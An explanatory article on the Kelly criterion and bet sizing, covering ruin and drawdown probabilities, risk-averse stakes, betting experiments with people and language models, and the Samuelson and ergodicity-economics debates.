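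Haghani and Dewey's experiment with the 60% coin gives some evidence that people bet more than the critical fraction, which is 38.9% for this coin. Scientific American's *The Gambling Strategy That's Guaranteed to Make Money* reports that 28% of the players went broke. A player can reach exactly zero only by betting everything left, so all of them must have bet far above the critical fraction at least once. The article compares the players' average winnings of $91 with the more than $3 million that an optimal strategy would make on average over 300 tosses. The $3 million is the expected result of staking the Kelly fraction of 20% each time with no cap on winnings. The median result of the same strategy is about $10,500.

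### Stakes that do not shrink after losses

Someone who always stakes the same number of dollars on a favourable even-money bet has a (q/p)^k chance of ever going broke, where k is the number of stakes in the starting bankroll. De Moivre found a proof in 1711, and LibreTexts' *Gambler's Ruin* has a simplified form of it as an exercise. Suppose a bankroll of k stakes has the score (q/p)^k. The next bet changes the score to (q/p)^(k+1) with probability p or (q/p)^(k−1) with probability q. These average to (q/p)^k, so the expected score never changes. A bettor who goes broke ends with a score of 1, and the score of one who never does approaches zero because the bankroll grows without limit. The starting score must therefore equal the chance of going broke.

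With the 51% coin, a bettor who starts with 20 stakes has a 45% chance of ever going broke. Suppose two people start with $1,000, and one always stakes $50 while the other always stakes 5% of the current bankroll, so their first bets are the same. The first person has a 55% chance of never going broke, and in that case makes about a dollar per toss in the long run. The second person's bankroll is sure to shrink towards zero. The outcomes differ because $50 becomes a smaller fraction of the bankroll as the money grows. It falls to 4% at $1,250 and to the Kelly fraction of 2% at $2,500. The first person's chance of going broke before the bankroll doubles is 31%, which is most of the 45% total.

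Whelan (2025) shows in *Ruin Probabilities for Strategies with Asymmetric Risk* that betting on rare, large wins is also dangerous with fixed stakes. His investor stakes 1% of the starting capital on each trade, has an edge of 1%, and stops after going broke or tripling the starting capital. The chance of going broke is 13% if a win is as large as a loss, 34% if it is twice as large, and 64% if it is twenty times as large. The expected return on each trade is the same in all three cases, but the variance is about 1, 2 and 20 times the square of the stake.

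Raising the stake after wins and never lowering it after losses is more dangerous. Suppose a bettor always stakes 5% of the highest bankroll he has reached. Twenty losses in a row would bankrupt him, and in an endless series of tosses he goes broke with probability one. This usually happens before such a run comes, over a longer spell with slightly more losses than wins. With the 51% coin, he has a 3.1% chance after each new high of going broke before the next, which would add only 5% to his bankroll. He has about a 38% chance of going broke before he doubles his money, and about a 5% chance of reaching 100 times his starting sum. His expected bankroll still grows by 1.7% from one new high to the next.

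The same habit ruins a bettor who stakes only 1% of his highest bankroll so far. He has a 5% chance of going broke before doubling his money, and is certain to go broke if he never stops. Someone who stakes 1% of his current bankroll on the same coin is certain to grow richer in the long run.

### How far the bankroll can fall along the way

A positive growth rate guarantees that the bankroll grows in the end, but it may first fall a long way. The chance that it ever falls to a fraction x of the starting sum can be found in the same way as the chance of going broke. This time the score is V^(−a), where V is the bankroll as a multiple of the starting sum and a is a number chosen so that the expected score never changes. With the approximation for small stakes, a bettor who stakes c times the Kelly fraction has a = 2/c − 1. The score starts at 1. It reaches x^(−a) if the bankroll falls to x,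 and it goes to zero if the bankroll grows without ever falling that far. The chance of ever falling to x is therefore

x^(2/c − 1)

Thorp gives this formula and notes that earlier versions of his chapter had the exponent wrong by a factor of 2. Under the formula, choosing a stake means trading off faster growth against a smaller risk of large losses.

| Stake (multiple of the Kelly fraction) | Stake on the 51% coin | Growth rate (share of the maximum) | Chance of ever falling to half | Chance of ever falling to a tenth | Chance of doubling before halving |
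|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | 1% | 75% | 12.5% | 0.1% | 89% |
| 1 | 2% | 100% | 50% | 10% | 67% |
| 1½ | 3% | 75% | 79% | 46% | 56% |
| 2 | 4% | 0 | 100% | 100% | 50% |

A bettor who stakes the Kelly fraction has a probability x of ever falling to a fraction x of the starting bankroll, so half of all such bettors will at some time have only half of what they started with. Halving the stake reduces the growth rate by a quarter and lowers the chance of ever falling to half the starting bankroll to one in eight. Thorp concludes from the experience of gamblers and investors, including blackjack teams, that most people strongly prefer to stake about half the Kelly fraction.

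These chances are for falls measured from the starting sum. A fall of half from the highest sum reached so far is certain to happen eventually at any of these stakes, because each new high is another point from which the sum can halve.

At twice the Kelly fraction, the bankroll is sure to fall eventually to any given fraction of the starting sum, even though its median hardly changes. In theory it also recovers every time. In practice, Thorp writes, bettors generally give up during a large fall or have too little left for the minimum bet.

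## How risk-averse utility sets the stake

A bettor who dislikes large falls can stake less and accept slower growth. If the bettor maximises expected utility, its relative risk aversion, γ, determines the stake. An agent with γ above zero never stakes its whole bankroll on a bet it could lose, so it cannot be ruined in the strict sense of having nothing. But it may still stake more than the critical fraction, in which case its bankroll almost surely shrinks towards zero. On a coin with a small edge, this happens when γ is below about one half.

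### The stake for a given γ

Suppose an agent with constant relative risk aversion stakes a fraction f of its bankroll V on an even-money coin that wins with probability p. Its expected utility, leaving out a constant, is

[p(1 + f)^(1−γ) + q(1 − f)^(1−γ)] × V^(1−γ) / (1 − γ)

One more dollar on the coin adds a dollar if the bet wins and removes one if it loses. The next dollar at wealth W is worth W^(−γ), so the agent keeps raising its stake until the possible gain and the possible loss, weighted by their probabilities, are worth the same:

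p(1 + f)^(−γ) = q(1 − f)^(−γ)

Solving for f gives

f = (p^(1/γ) − q^(1/γ)) / (p^(1/γ) + q^(1/γ))

At γ = 1 this is p − q, the Kelly fraction. For any γ, the optimal fraction depends on neither V nor the number of bets left. By backward induction, the best achievable expected utility with n bets left is a positive constant times V^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or ln V plus a constant when γ = 1. The agent can therefore treat every bet as if it were the last, as the linear agent does.

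*Gambling and Rényi Divergence* (Bleuler, Lapidoth and Pfister, 2019) proves a more general formula for a race with any number of horses. The gambler divides the whole bankroll among the horses. When all the horses pay the same odds, each gets a share proportional to its chance of winning raised to the power 1/γ. A coin flip is a race between two horses. If heads has a 60% chance, a gambler with γ = 2 puts 55% of the bankroll on heads and 45% on tails. The tails bet cancels an equal amount on heads, which leaves a net stake of 10% on heads.

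The table gives the stake on the 60% coin for several values of γ. The growth rate turns negative as γ falls from 0.5 to 0.25.

| γ | Stake fraction | Approximation: mean / (γ × variance) | Growth rate per bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (linear) | 100% | none | minus infinity |
| 0.1 | 96.6% | over 100% | −0.95 |
| 0.25 | 67.0% | 83.3% | −0.136 |
| 0.5 (square root) | 38.5% | 41.7% | 0.001 |
| 1 (logarithmic) | 20.0% | 20.8% | 0.020 |
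| 2 | 10.1% | 10.4% | 0.015 |
| 4 | 5.1% | 5.2% | 0.009 |

The approximation in the third column works for any bet with small returns on the bankroll:

f ≈ mean profit / (γ × variance)

where the mean and the variance are per unit staked. Since the Kelly fraction is about the mean over the variance, an agent with risk aversion γ stakes about 1/γ of the Kelly fraction. Ziemba and MacLean, in *Using the Kelly Criterion for Investing*, write that this rule is exact for assets with lognormal returns, and they cite a warning by Thorp that it can be very poor elsewhere.

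The 1/γ rule can be a poor approximation, as one of Ziemba and MacLean's examples shows. The investor Mohnish Pabrai bought into Stewart Enterprises when, on Thorp's figures, the investment had an 80% chance of at least doubling within two years, a 19% chance of breaking even and a 1% chance of losing everything. If "at least doubling" is treated as exactly doubling, the Kelly fraction is 97.5%. The 1/γ rule would have an investor with γ = 2 stake half of that, about 49%, but the stake that maximises his expected utility is 80%. Pabrai invested 10%. Ziemba and MacLean think a stake far below 97.5% was sensible, because he had other opportunities and might have misjudged the probabilities.

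### Maximising expected utility and shrinking towards zero

A stake of c times the Kelly fraction gives about c(2 − c) times the highest possible growth rate, so an agent that stakes 1/γ times the Kelly fraction gets about (2γ − 1)/γ² times that rate. This ratio is 1 at γ = 1, three quarters at γ = 2, and zero at γ = ½. An agent with γ below ½ stakes more than twice the Kelly fraction, and so more than the critical fraction.

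The table shows this for the 51% coin. Each agent starts with a bankroll of 1 and makes 10,000 bets, staking the fraction of its bankroll that maximises its own expected utility. The last column gives the certain sum that the agent would value as much as the whole series of bets.

| γ | Stake fraction | Growth rate per toss | Median bankroll | Certain sum as good as the bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
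| 2 | 1.0% | 0.00015 | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 2.0% | 0.00020 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| 0.5 | 4.0% | just above 0 | 1.0 | 55 |
| 0.4 | 5.0% | −0.00025 | 0.08 | 148 |
| 0.2 | 10.0% | −0.0030 | 10⁻¹³ | 21,600 |
| 0 | 100% | minus infinity | 0 | 10⁸⁶ |

The agent with γ = 0.4 chooses the 5% stake, which sends the bankroll to zero with probability one if the agent keeps betting forever. The agent is risk-averse: it refuses fair bets, and doubling its wealth cuts the value of its next dollar by about a quarter. But it would rather make these 10,000 bets than take 140 times its bankroll in cash, even though it would lose money in most runs. If it had to stake the Kelly fraction instead, it would value the bets at only about 25 times its bankroll.

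The reason is the same as for the linear agent, but the effect is weaker. For γ = 0.4, utility rises with V^0.6, so a run that multiplies the bankroll by a million multiplies V^0.6 by about 4,000. Such runs are rare, but common enough that the expected value of V^0.6 grows by 0.03% per toss and reaches about 20 times its starting value after 10,000 tosses. It grows without limit as the bets go on, while the bankroll dwindles in almost every run.

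Arcos, Renner and Oppenheim (2025), in *A resource theory of gambling*, derive the same family of stakes for a gambler who wants the best chance of reaching a target return in a limited number of bets. Suppose the target is to multiply the bankroll by 270,000 in 10,000 tosses of the 51% coin. Among strategies that always stake the same fraction of the bankroll, staking 5% gives the best chance, about one in 700. An agent with γ = 0.4 also stakes 5%, so it bets as if it had that target.

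The threshold is only approximately one half. On an even-money coin, an agent with γ = ½ always stakes slightly less than the critical fraction. On the 51% coin, it stakes 3.9984%, against a critical fraction of 3.9989%. The threshold is 0.4999 for that coin, 0.493 for the 60% coin and 0.451 for the 75% coin. For bets that win rarely and pay well, it can be above one half. *The Kelly Criterion* gives the example of a five-to-one bet on a six with a loaded die that shows six 20% of the time. The edge is 0.2, as with the 60% coin, but the Kelly fraction is only 4%. An agent with γ = ½ stakes 8.6% on this die, just over the critical fraction of 8.4%, so its bankroll slowly shrinks. The threshold for this bet is 0.511.

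Just above the threshold, the bankroll grows but has a high risk of large falls. For small edges, substituting c = 1/γ into the formula for falls gives a probability of x^(2γ−1) that the bankroll ever falls to a fraction x of its starting value. With γ = 0.6, the bankroll grows at 56% of the highest possible rate, but it has an 87% chance of falling to half its starting value at some point and a 63% chance of falling to a tenth.

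Ziemba and MacLean conclude that the logarithm is the riskiest utility function anyone should consider. Three of their investor types come from letters by the economist Paul Samuelson. Tom has square-root utility, Dick has logarithmic utility, and Harriet, with γ = 2, stakes about half as much as Dick. Ziemba and MacLean say Tom overbets, because staking more than the Kelly fraction lowers both growth and safety. An agent with γ = 0.75 grows its bankroll as fast as one with γ = 1.5, but has a 71% chance of ever falling to half its starting bankroll, compared with 25% for the other agent. This is a strong objection to the larger stake for anyone who judges by growth and safety alone. But an agent with γ = 0.75 also cares how large the bankroll becomes in lucky runs, and the larger stake is better by its own utility function.

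### Reading γ from what people stake

If people maximised expected utility, it should be possible to infer their γ from their stakes. Ziemba and MacLean report an estimate of 1.25 for John Maynard Keynes, who ran the endowment of King's College, Cambridge, from 1927 to 1945. A γ of 1.25 means staking about 80% of the Kelly fraction. They describe Warren Buffett and George Soros as full Kelly bettors because both held few positions and put up with many losing months. In September 2008 Soros's fund had half of its reported share portfolio in the oil producer Petrobras.

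A weakness of this kind of evidence is that the stake in the formula depends on the edge as well as on γ, and only the investor knows what edge he thought he had. A large position can therefore come from a low γ or from high confidence. Victor Haghani and Richard Dewey avoided most of this difficulty in their coin experiment, in *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, by telling the players the odds.

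The 61 players, 49 men and 12 women, were mostly students of economics and finance and young professionals at finance firms. Each had $25 and half an hour to bet on a coin with a 60% chance of heads, and the odds were stated in bold type. Payouts were capped at $250, but the players did not know the size of the cap at the start. They could stake any part of their balance, to the cent, on heads or tails, and had to stay in the room even if they lost everything. They bet on 7,253 tosses in total, about 119 each out of a possible 300, and 59.6% of the tosses they bet on came up heads.

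Only 21% of the players reached the cap, which the experimenters defined as finishing with at least $200. Another 28% went bust, defined as finishing with less than $2, so a player could go bust without ever staking everything. The remaining 51% ended with $75 on average. Across all players, the average payout was $91, and a third finished with less than they had started with. Very cautious play also lowered the chance of reaching the cap. In the experimenters' simulations, a player who always staked 5% of their money reached it only about 70% of the time, compared with 95% at the best stakes.

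Eighteen players staked their whole balance on a single toss at some point, and some of these bets were on tails. Forty-one players, or two thirds, bet on tails at least once, and 29 did so more than five times. Some players raised their stakes after losses, believing this was best. Others made small, constant bets.

#### What the experiment can say about utility

The players' average stake is weak evidence of anyone's γ, because they moved between very small and very large bets. The average was 15% of the balance, which by the formula corresponds to a γ of about 1.3. But varying the stake this much gives much slower growth than staking the average every time. Someone who stakes 5% on three tosses and 45% on the fourth also averages 15%, but their balance grows at only about 13% of the rate of someone who always stakes 15%.

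Money outside the game also affects how much a player should stake. A student with $5,000 in savings and γ = 2 would want to stake about $500 on a single toss of a 60% coin, so for one toss he should stake the whole $25. The experimenters note in a footnote that players should have been less averse to risk than if the $25 were all they had. The cap, by contrast, gives even a player with linear utility a reason to bet cautiously. A small stake could therefore come from risk aversion or a shrewd guess about the cap, and a large one from low risk aversion, savings or a mistake.

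The bets on tails are more informative, because no utility function can justify them. For any stake, heads and tails offer the same two results, and heads gives the better one 60% of the time, so anyone who prefers more money to less should choose heads, whatever their attitude to risk. Curiosity or doubt about the coin might explain one or two bets on tails, but three quarters of the players who answered a question about the bias afterwards said they believed it was 60%. The 13 players who chose tails more than a quarter of the time were more likely to do so after a run of heads. This looks like the gambler's fallacy, the belief that tails becomes due.

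Ignorance of bet sizing better explains much of the rest. Only five of the 61 had heard of the Kelly criterion, and the experimenters found in interviews that staking a constant share of the balance was surprisingly unintuitive to players. Their betting did not improve over the half hour. Having heard of the rule did not guarantee good results, since one of the five barely doubled his money and another only broke even after about 100 tosses. The experimenters thought players would do better on a second attempt after discussing the theory, but they did not test this or include a group that learned the rule beforehand. *The Kelly Criterion* also notes that only a few players may have taken the game seriously. A player with $25 of someone else's money and half an hour to fill might bet everything out of boredom.

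### Language models with a bankroll

Two recent tests put language models in a similar position. In the first, the odds were known, as with the coin. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, gave the same gambling task to five models and to 120 people recruited at two Chinese universities. A coin is hidden in one of ten boxes, and the player sees how many are red and how many are blue. The player picks a colour and stakes 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 95% of their current points at even money. The 64 rounds are split into phases of eight, points reset to 100 at the start of each phase, and players are told to make as many points as possible.

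When the boxes were split six to four, people staked about 25%, and they staked more as the split became more favourable. o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 staked around 90% whatever the split. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed above 60%, GPT-4o generally below 50% and Gemini 1.5 Pro typically under 30%. The models nearly always picked the more likely colour, but people often did not.

When the split is six to four, 25% is the best of the five stakes for any γ between about 0.5 and 1.3, and 95% is the best only for γ below about 0.15. Li and colleagues call staking 95% in every round the strategy that maximises expected utility, which is true only if utility is linear, or nearly linear, in points. In a phase that includes each of the eight possible splits once, this strategy turns 100 points into about 2,060 on average, but the median result is about 14. High stakes earned o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 the highest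 total scores, but they don't show that the models have a stable preference for risk, because the models were instructed to earn points, with no value placed on safety.

In the second test, the goal was long-run growth and the models had to find their own edge. Grady, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *KellyBench*, had five leading models of early 2026, since superseded, bet on the 2023–24 season of the English Premier League. Each model bet on the season five times, with a starting bankroll scaled to £100,000, past match data and the bookmakers' actual odds. All five models lost money on average, from 8% for GPT-5.4 to 90% for Kimi K2.5. Three of the 25 runs made a profit, and six ended with nothing.

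Nearly every model discussed the Kelly criterion in its reasoning, but in nine runs the bet sizes followed no principled rule, and in seven the model wrote code to compute Kelly stakes and never used it. In one run, Kimi K2.5 had a correct function for staking a quarter of the Kelly fraction, but it ended by accidentally betting about £114,000, or 98% of its remaining money, on a match between Burnley and Luton.

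Even so, the models lost mainly because they had no edge, not because of how they staked. The bookmakers' margin was about 5.3%, and the models' forecasts were less accurate than the odds. Without an edge, the right stake is zero for every γ, including γ = 0, and the rules let models sit out by placing penny bets. One run of GPT-5.4 worked out that it had no edge and bet pennies for the rest of the season. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) saw the opposite behaviour on a slot machine with a built-in loss of 10%. Models that could choose their own stakes went bankrupt in 5% to 72% of games, compared with at most 3.1% when the bet was fixed at $10.

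## Is long-run ruin a reason for a linear agent to bet less?

An agent with linear utility stakes everything on each favourable bet, and after a few dozen bets it almost certainly has nothing. Many people take this as proof that it bets badly. Some writers go further and argue that the Kelly stake is best for anyone who bets repeatedly, whatever their utility function. Most economists reject that claim. The two sides mostly agree on the arithmetic but disagree about what a bettor should try to maximise.

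### Breiman's theorem

Kelly compared two gamblers in an endless game, one staking the Kelly fraction and the other a different fixed fraction. He showed that, with probability one, the first gambler eventually gets ahead and stays ahead. His reason for using the logarithm "has nothing to do with" the value a gambler puts on money, so the result holds whatever the gamblers' preferences. Kelly noted that he had not proved it against gamblers who vary the fraction they stake. The statistician Leo Breiman proved that case in 1961.

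Breiman's theorem, as Thorp states it, compares a bettor who maximises the expected logarithm of the bankroll at every step with one who follows any "essentially different" strategy. With probability one, the ratio of the first bankroll to the second grows without limit. Two strategies are essentially different if the gap between their expected logarithms grows faster than the standard deviation of that gap. Every fixed fraction other than the Kelly fraction meets this condition. Staking 3% on the first hundred tosses of the 51% coin and 2% after that does not meet it, because the gap stops growing after the hundredth toss.

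Breiman also proved that no strategy has a noticeably shorter expected time to reach a target sum than the Kelly strategy as the target gets larger. For a bettor who always stakes the same fraction, the expected number of bets needed to multiply the bankroll by C is about ln C divided by the growth rate. On the 51% coin, a thousandfold gain takes about 34,500 tosses at the Kelly stake of 2% and about 46,000 at 1% or 3%.

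Everyone would rather be richer, and the Kelly bettor almost certainly ends up richer, but it does not follow that everyone should bet the Kelly fraction. Kelly thought that, in a game with a fixed end, the choice depended on the gambler's values. The economist Harry Markowitz came close to recommending the Kelly fraction for everyone. He wrote that an investor who reinvests everything for the long run should maximise the expected logarithm, and that people with certain other utility functions act absurdly when the series is long. Thorp, one of the Kelly criterion's main champions, called Markowitz's position "unsubstantiated and unreasonable".

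### Samuelson's false corollary

Paul Samuelson attacked the inference for more than forty years, most directly in *The "Fallacy" of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences* (1971, reprinted 2011). He accepted the theorem that, over a long enough series, the Kelly bettor will almost certainly end with more money, and therefore more utility, than someone following another rule. He called it a false corollary that the Kelly bettor must then have higher *expected* utility. Ten tosses of the 60% coin are enough to show the difference between the two claims. In the table, both bettors start with a bankroll of 1 and bet on the same tosses.

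| | Staking everything | Staking the Kelly fraction (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected final bankroll | 6.19 | 1.48 |
| Median final bankroll | 0 | 1.22 |
| Best possible result | 1,024 | 6.19 |
| Chance of ending richer than the other bettor | 0.6% | 99.4% |

The Kelly bettor reaches 6.19, the all-in bettor's expected result, only by winning all ten tosses. Each win multiplies the Kelly bettor's money by 1 + m, which equals 2p, and each all-in bet multiplies expected wealth by the same factor. So over any number of even-money bets, a Kelly bettor who wins every one ends with exactly the all-in bettor's expected wealth.

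Adding more bets doesn't support the corollary. After 100 tosses, the Kelly bettor's expected bankroll is about 50 and the all-in bettor's is 82.8 million, while the chance that the all-in bettor is ahead has fallen to 7 × 10⁻²³. As the series gets longer, the Kelly bettor becomes more likely to be ahead, but the all-in bettor's lead in expected wealth also grows.

Thorp agreed that the corollary was false and noted that he had already published linear utility as a counterexample. He and a colleague also proved that if two risk-averse utility functions rank some gambles differently, there is a single bet on which their best stakes differ. He recommended the Kelly stake only to people whose goal is to be almost sure of having more than they would under another strategy. He thought this goal suited most institutional portfolio managers, and wealthy families who spend little of what they own.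 The Kelly stake can be useless for people with other goals. Someone who needs 1,024 times the starting sum after ten even-money bets can get it only by staking everything each time, because staking even 99% gives at most 974 times.

The Kelly stake can also be wrong for people more cautious than the Kelly bettor. In *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* (1979, reprinted 2011), Samuelson granted that the log maximiser will "with odds that go to one as N soars, beat me", but he still preferred to act on his own taste for risk. He gave an example in letters to William Ziemba, who discusses them in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth* (2016). A stock turns each dollar into $4 or 25 cents with equal probability. Dick, who has logarithmic utility, puts half his money into it each time. Harriet, who is more cautious (γ = 2), puts in two ninths.

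Suppose Dick persuades Harriet to copy his stake. Over ten rounds, her median result rises from about 5 times her starting money to about 9 times. But by her utility function, ten rounds at her own stake are as good as a certain 2.9 times her money, while ten rounds at Dick's stake are only as good as a certain 1.0 times, which she could have by not playing. The loss compounds with each round. Harriet would be richer with Dick's stake in almost every long series, but she would give up protection in the bad runs, which matter most to her. A linear agent would have the opposite objection to the Kelly stake, because it would give up gains in the best runs.

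Samuelson also objected that choosing whichever option will probably leave you richer can produce a cycle, in which you prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Thorp illustrates this with three dice. One has a 3 on every face, another has four 4s and two 1s, and the last has two 5s and four 2s. The die with 4s beats the die with 3s two times in three, the die with 3s beats the die with 5s two times in three, and the die with 5s beats the die with 4s five times in nine. Thorp answers that such cycles cannot occur when "probably" is replaced by "almost certainly". If A beats B 99% of the time and B beats C 99% of the time, then A beats C at least 98% of the time.

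His answer works only for a series long enough to make the Kelly bettor's lead nearly certain. On a single toss of the 60% coin, anyone who stakes more than the Kelly fraction finishes ahead of the Kelly bettor 60% of the time. Over two tosses, anyone who stakes less than the Kelly fraction finishes ahead 64% of the time.

### Refusing one bet and accepting a hundred

Samuelson's *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963) describes a simpler form of the same reasoning, which he had met over lunch. He offered colleagues a bet on one coin toss in which they would win $200 if they called it correctly and lose $100 if they did not. One of them refused, because he would feel the loss of $100 more than the gain of $200, but said he would take a hundred such bets. Over a hundred tosses he was almost sure to come out ahead, with an expected profit of $5,000 and about a 1 in 2,300 chance of losing any money.

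Samuelson replied with a theorem that someone who would turn down a bet at every level of wealth he could reach during a series of such bets should also turn down the series. After 99 of the hundred tosses, he would rather skip the last one, whatever has happened so far, so he prefers a series of 99 to a series of 100. By the same reasoning, he prefers 98 to 99, and so on down to none. The colleague had considered only the probability of a gain and ignored the size of the rare losses, which could reach $10,000.

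The condition about every level of wealth is hard to meet. For example, a person with logarithmic utility accepts the single toss as soon as he owns more than $200. Samuelson warns in his last footnote that someone who refuses one toss now, but would accept it if he were richer, may be right to take a long series. Conversely, a person with logarithmic utility and $9,000 should take a single toss but refuse a binding contract for a hundred, because the contract has a less than one in 10²⁴ chance of leaving him with nothing or in debt.

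Conversely, if an agent would accept a bet at every level of wealth it could reach, adding one more such bet to a series always raises its expected utility. This agrees with the backward induction result for the linear agent.

Samuelson thought his colleague should have asked for a hundred tosses at a hundredth of the size, winning $2 or losing $1 each time. The expected profit would still be $50, as in the single large toss, but the standard deviation would fall from $150 to $15. Insurance companies likewise reduce risk by dividing it among more owners, not simply by insuring more ships. A risk-averse person gains a great deal from this division, while a linear agent is indifferent to it.

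### How long the long run is

The "eventually" in the theorem can mean a long time. On the same tosses of the 51% coin, Thorp's Kelly bettor, who stakes 2%, pulls ahead of a 1% bettor as slowly as of a 3% bettor. The table gives the Kelly bettor's chance of being ahead of the 1% bettor.

| Tosses | Chance that 2% leads 1%, on the same tosses | Chance that 2% leads 1%, on separate coins |
|---|---|---|
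| 10,000 | 69% | 59% |
| 40,000 | 84% | 67% |
| 160,000 | 98% | 81% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9999% | 99% |

At one toss a minute for eight hours a day, 160,000 tosses take 333 days. The 3% and 1% bettors remain practically level even after a million tosses, because their growth rates are almost identical. Thorp thinks the choice matters even when the lead grows slowly. A game with a 1.1% edge needs two million unit bets to have an 84% chance of having paid more than a game with a 1% edge, but it is still the better choice.

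Riskier bets take more plays to reach the long run. *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* (*Management Science*, 1993) presents theory and evidence that the long run can be very long for business ventures and undiversified speculative investments, though a moderate number of plays is enough when the risk is low.

Even a long series of very good bets does not guarantee a profit. In a simulation Ziemba reports, a Kelly bettor starts with $1,000 and makes 700 bets, each with an edge of 14%. Some pay even money and win 57% of the time, while others pay up to five to one and win as little as 19% of the time. The median result over 1,000 runs was about $17,300, and 166 runs ended above $100,000. But 130 runs made no profit, and the worst ended with $18. Staking half the Kelly fraction reduced the number of runs without a profit to 46, but only one run passed $100,000.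 Ziemba accepts Samuelson's claim that no series is long enough to make the Kelly strategy certain to win.

These long waits weaken the case for the Kelly stake over a slightly larger or smaller one, but they barely weaken the case for it over betting everything. On the 51% coin, the Kelly bettor has a 74% chance of being ahead of the all-in bettor after two tosses and a 99.9% chance after ten.

### Ergodicity economics

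The physicist Ole Peters has revived the case for maximising growth under the name of ergodicity economics. Physicists call a quantity ergodic if its average over many parallel systems at one moment equals its average over a long time in a single system. Peters argues that economists use the first average where a person, who lives only one life, should care about the second.

Peters's best-known example is a coin that raises a player's whole wealth by 50% or cuts it by 40%. Expected wealth grows by 5% a round, but a single player loses about 5% a round in the long run, because one win and one loss multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, and the square root of 0.9 is 0.949. After 100 rounds, 86% of players have less than they started with. If the player could choose his stake, the Kelly fraction would be a quarter of his wealth, by Thorp's formula f* = m/(ab) for a bet that wins b or loses a per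 unit staked, with expected gain m. At that stake, wealth grows by about 0.6% a round in the long run. The player in Peters's example loses in the long run because he has to stake everything, which is above the critical fraction of one half.

Peters and Alexander Adamou state the general rule in *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018). For each way in which wealth can change, there is a function of wealth, which they call the ergodicity transformation, whose average change equals its growth over time. The function is linear if gains and losses add to wealth and logarithmic if they multiply it. They argue that anyone who wants the fastest growth should use this function as a utility function, whatever their personality, and that an agent whose utility function does not match the way its wealth changes will end up with less wealth than one whose function does.

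For the linear agent in a series of multiplicative bets, that last claim holds with probability near one but fails on average, as in the ten-toss table. Peters does not think the average should count. In *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* (2011), he notes that his criterion is mathematically equivalent to Bernoulli's logarithm, but objects to Bernoulli's acceptance of Cramer's square root. He thinks a free choice of utility function "can be abused to justify reckless behaviour". In *The Ergodicity Problem in Economics* (2019), he argues that asking whether a quantity is ergodic resolves many puzzles in economic theory, and that experiments can test this.

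### The economists' replies

Economists already knew of this kind of gamble. The teaching sheet *Coin flip games*, from Fight Finance, takes a similar one from Samuelson's 1971 paper, in which each dollar becomes $2.70 or 30 cents with equal probability. Wealth grows by 50% a round on average but shrinks by 10% a round for a typical player.

Jason Doctor, Peter Wakker and Tong Wang argue in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem* (2020) that Peters misunderstands expected utility, which ranks probability distributions and makes no assumption about how anything develops over time. They say it can be used for a decision that will never be repeated and does not require anyone to receive the average. The standard justifications by Ramsey, von Neumann and Morgenstern, and Savage do not rely on repetition or on averages over people. Arcos and colleagues, who found that the two approaches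 lead to the same family of stakes, are less sure about single decisions. They think expected values are most meaningful when there are many bets, which makes it awkward to apply the theory to one.

Doctor and colleagues also argue against the growth rate as a goal. Suppose that someone with $10,000 must choose between two processes, each lasting three rounds. Process A divides wealth by 1,000 in every round, which leaves a thousandth of a cent. Process B multiplies wealth by 10 in each round, except that it has a 1 in 10,000 chance per round of dividing wealth by a one followed by 200,000 zeros. Practically anyone would choose B, which has a more than 99.9% chance of ending with $10 million. Yet A has the higher average growth rate, because B's tiny chance of a colossal loss outweighs everything else in the average logarithm.

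The example depends on having only three rounds. Over 100,000 rounds the disaster would almost surely happen several times, and B would leave the agent with even less than A. But the example does show that the growth rate can be a very poor guide to a short series, where the law of large numbers doesn't help. It also counts against logarithmic utility, which ranks A above B for the same reason.

Alexis Akira Toda's *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience* (2023) compares the growth rule with expected utility theory for an investor who divides money between a safe asset and a risky one. Under the growth rule, the share in the risky asset equals its extra expected return divided by the variance of its return. Expected utility theory divides that share by the investor's risk aversion, γ, so the two agree only when γ is 1. If the risky asset has an expected return 6 percentage points higher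 than the safe one and a volatility of 20%, the growth rule requires everybody to borrow and invest 150% of their wealth in it. Under expected utility theory, an investor with γ = 1 does the same, but one with γ = 3 invests 50%.

Toda then asks how much a person with a changing income should save when young, in middle age and in retirement. He writes that expected utility theory can answer this but growth maximisation cannot, because it assigns no value to spending. Doctor and colleagues similarly object that people care about what they can spend along the way, not only about their wealth at the end. This is a real gap in growth maximisation. Toda's charge of pseudoscience is weaker. He bases it partly on the claim that growth maximisation has few testable implications, but he names one himself, the investment share above, and experimenters have tested others.

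### Testing the theories on people

If each person has one fixed utility function, it should describe their choices equally well whether gains and losses add to their wealth or multiply it. If people instead try to maximise the growth of their wealth, they should act as if their utility were linear when gains and losses add and logarithmic when they multiply.

David Meder and colleagues tested this in *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* and found that people became more averse to risk when gambles multiplied their wealth. The 18 participants came on two days and started each day with 1,000 Danish kroner, about $155. They first learned what each of nine images did to their balance by watching it change. On one day, the images added or subtracted up to 428 kroner. On the other, they multiplied the balance by factors from roughly a half to roughly two. Participants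 then made 312 choices a day between pairs of gambles, without seeing the results as they went. Each gamble gave an equal chance of either of two images. At the end of the day, the experimenters picked ten of the chosen gambles at random and applied their outcomes to the balance.

The participants' choices fitted a roughly linear utility function on the additive day and a roughly logarithmic one on the multiplicative day. A growth-maximisation model predicted this shift better than the standard models, including prospect theory, a psychological account of choice under risk.

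Doctor and colleagues, who discussed an early version of the study, suggest other possible explanations for the result. Participants received only the final sum, but the analysis treated each choice as if it were the only one and paid out at once. The effect of repeated multiplication on a balance is also harder to work out than that of repeated addition, and people tend to be more cautious when they cannot judge the odds. The experimenters also replaced sequences that would have ended below zero or above 4,000 kroner. If participants had known about the upper limit, even a linear agent could have been cautious.

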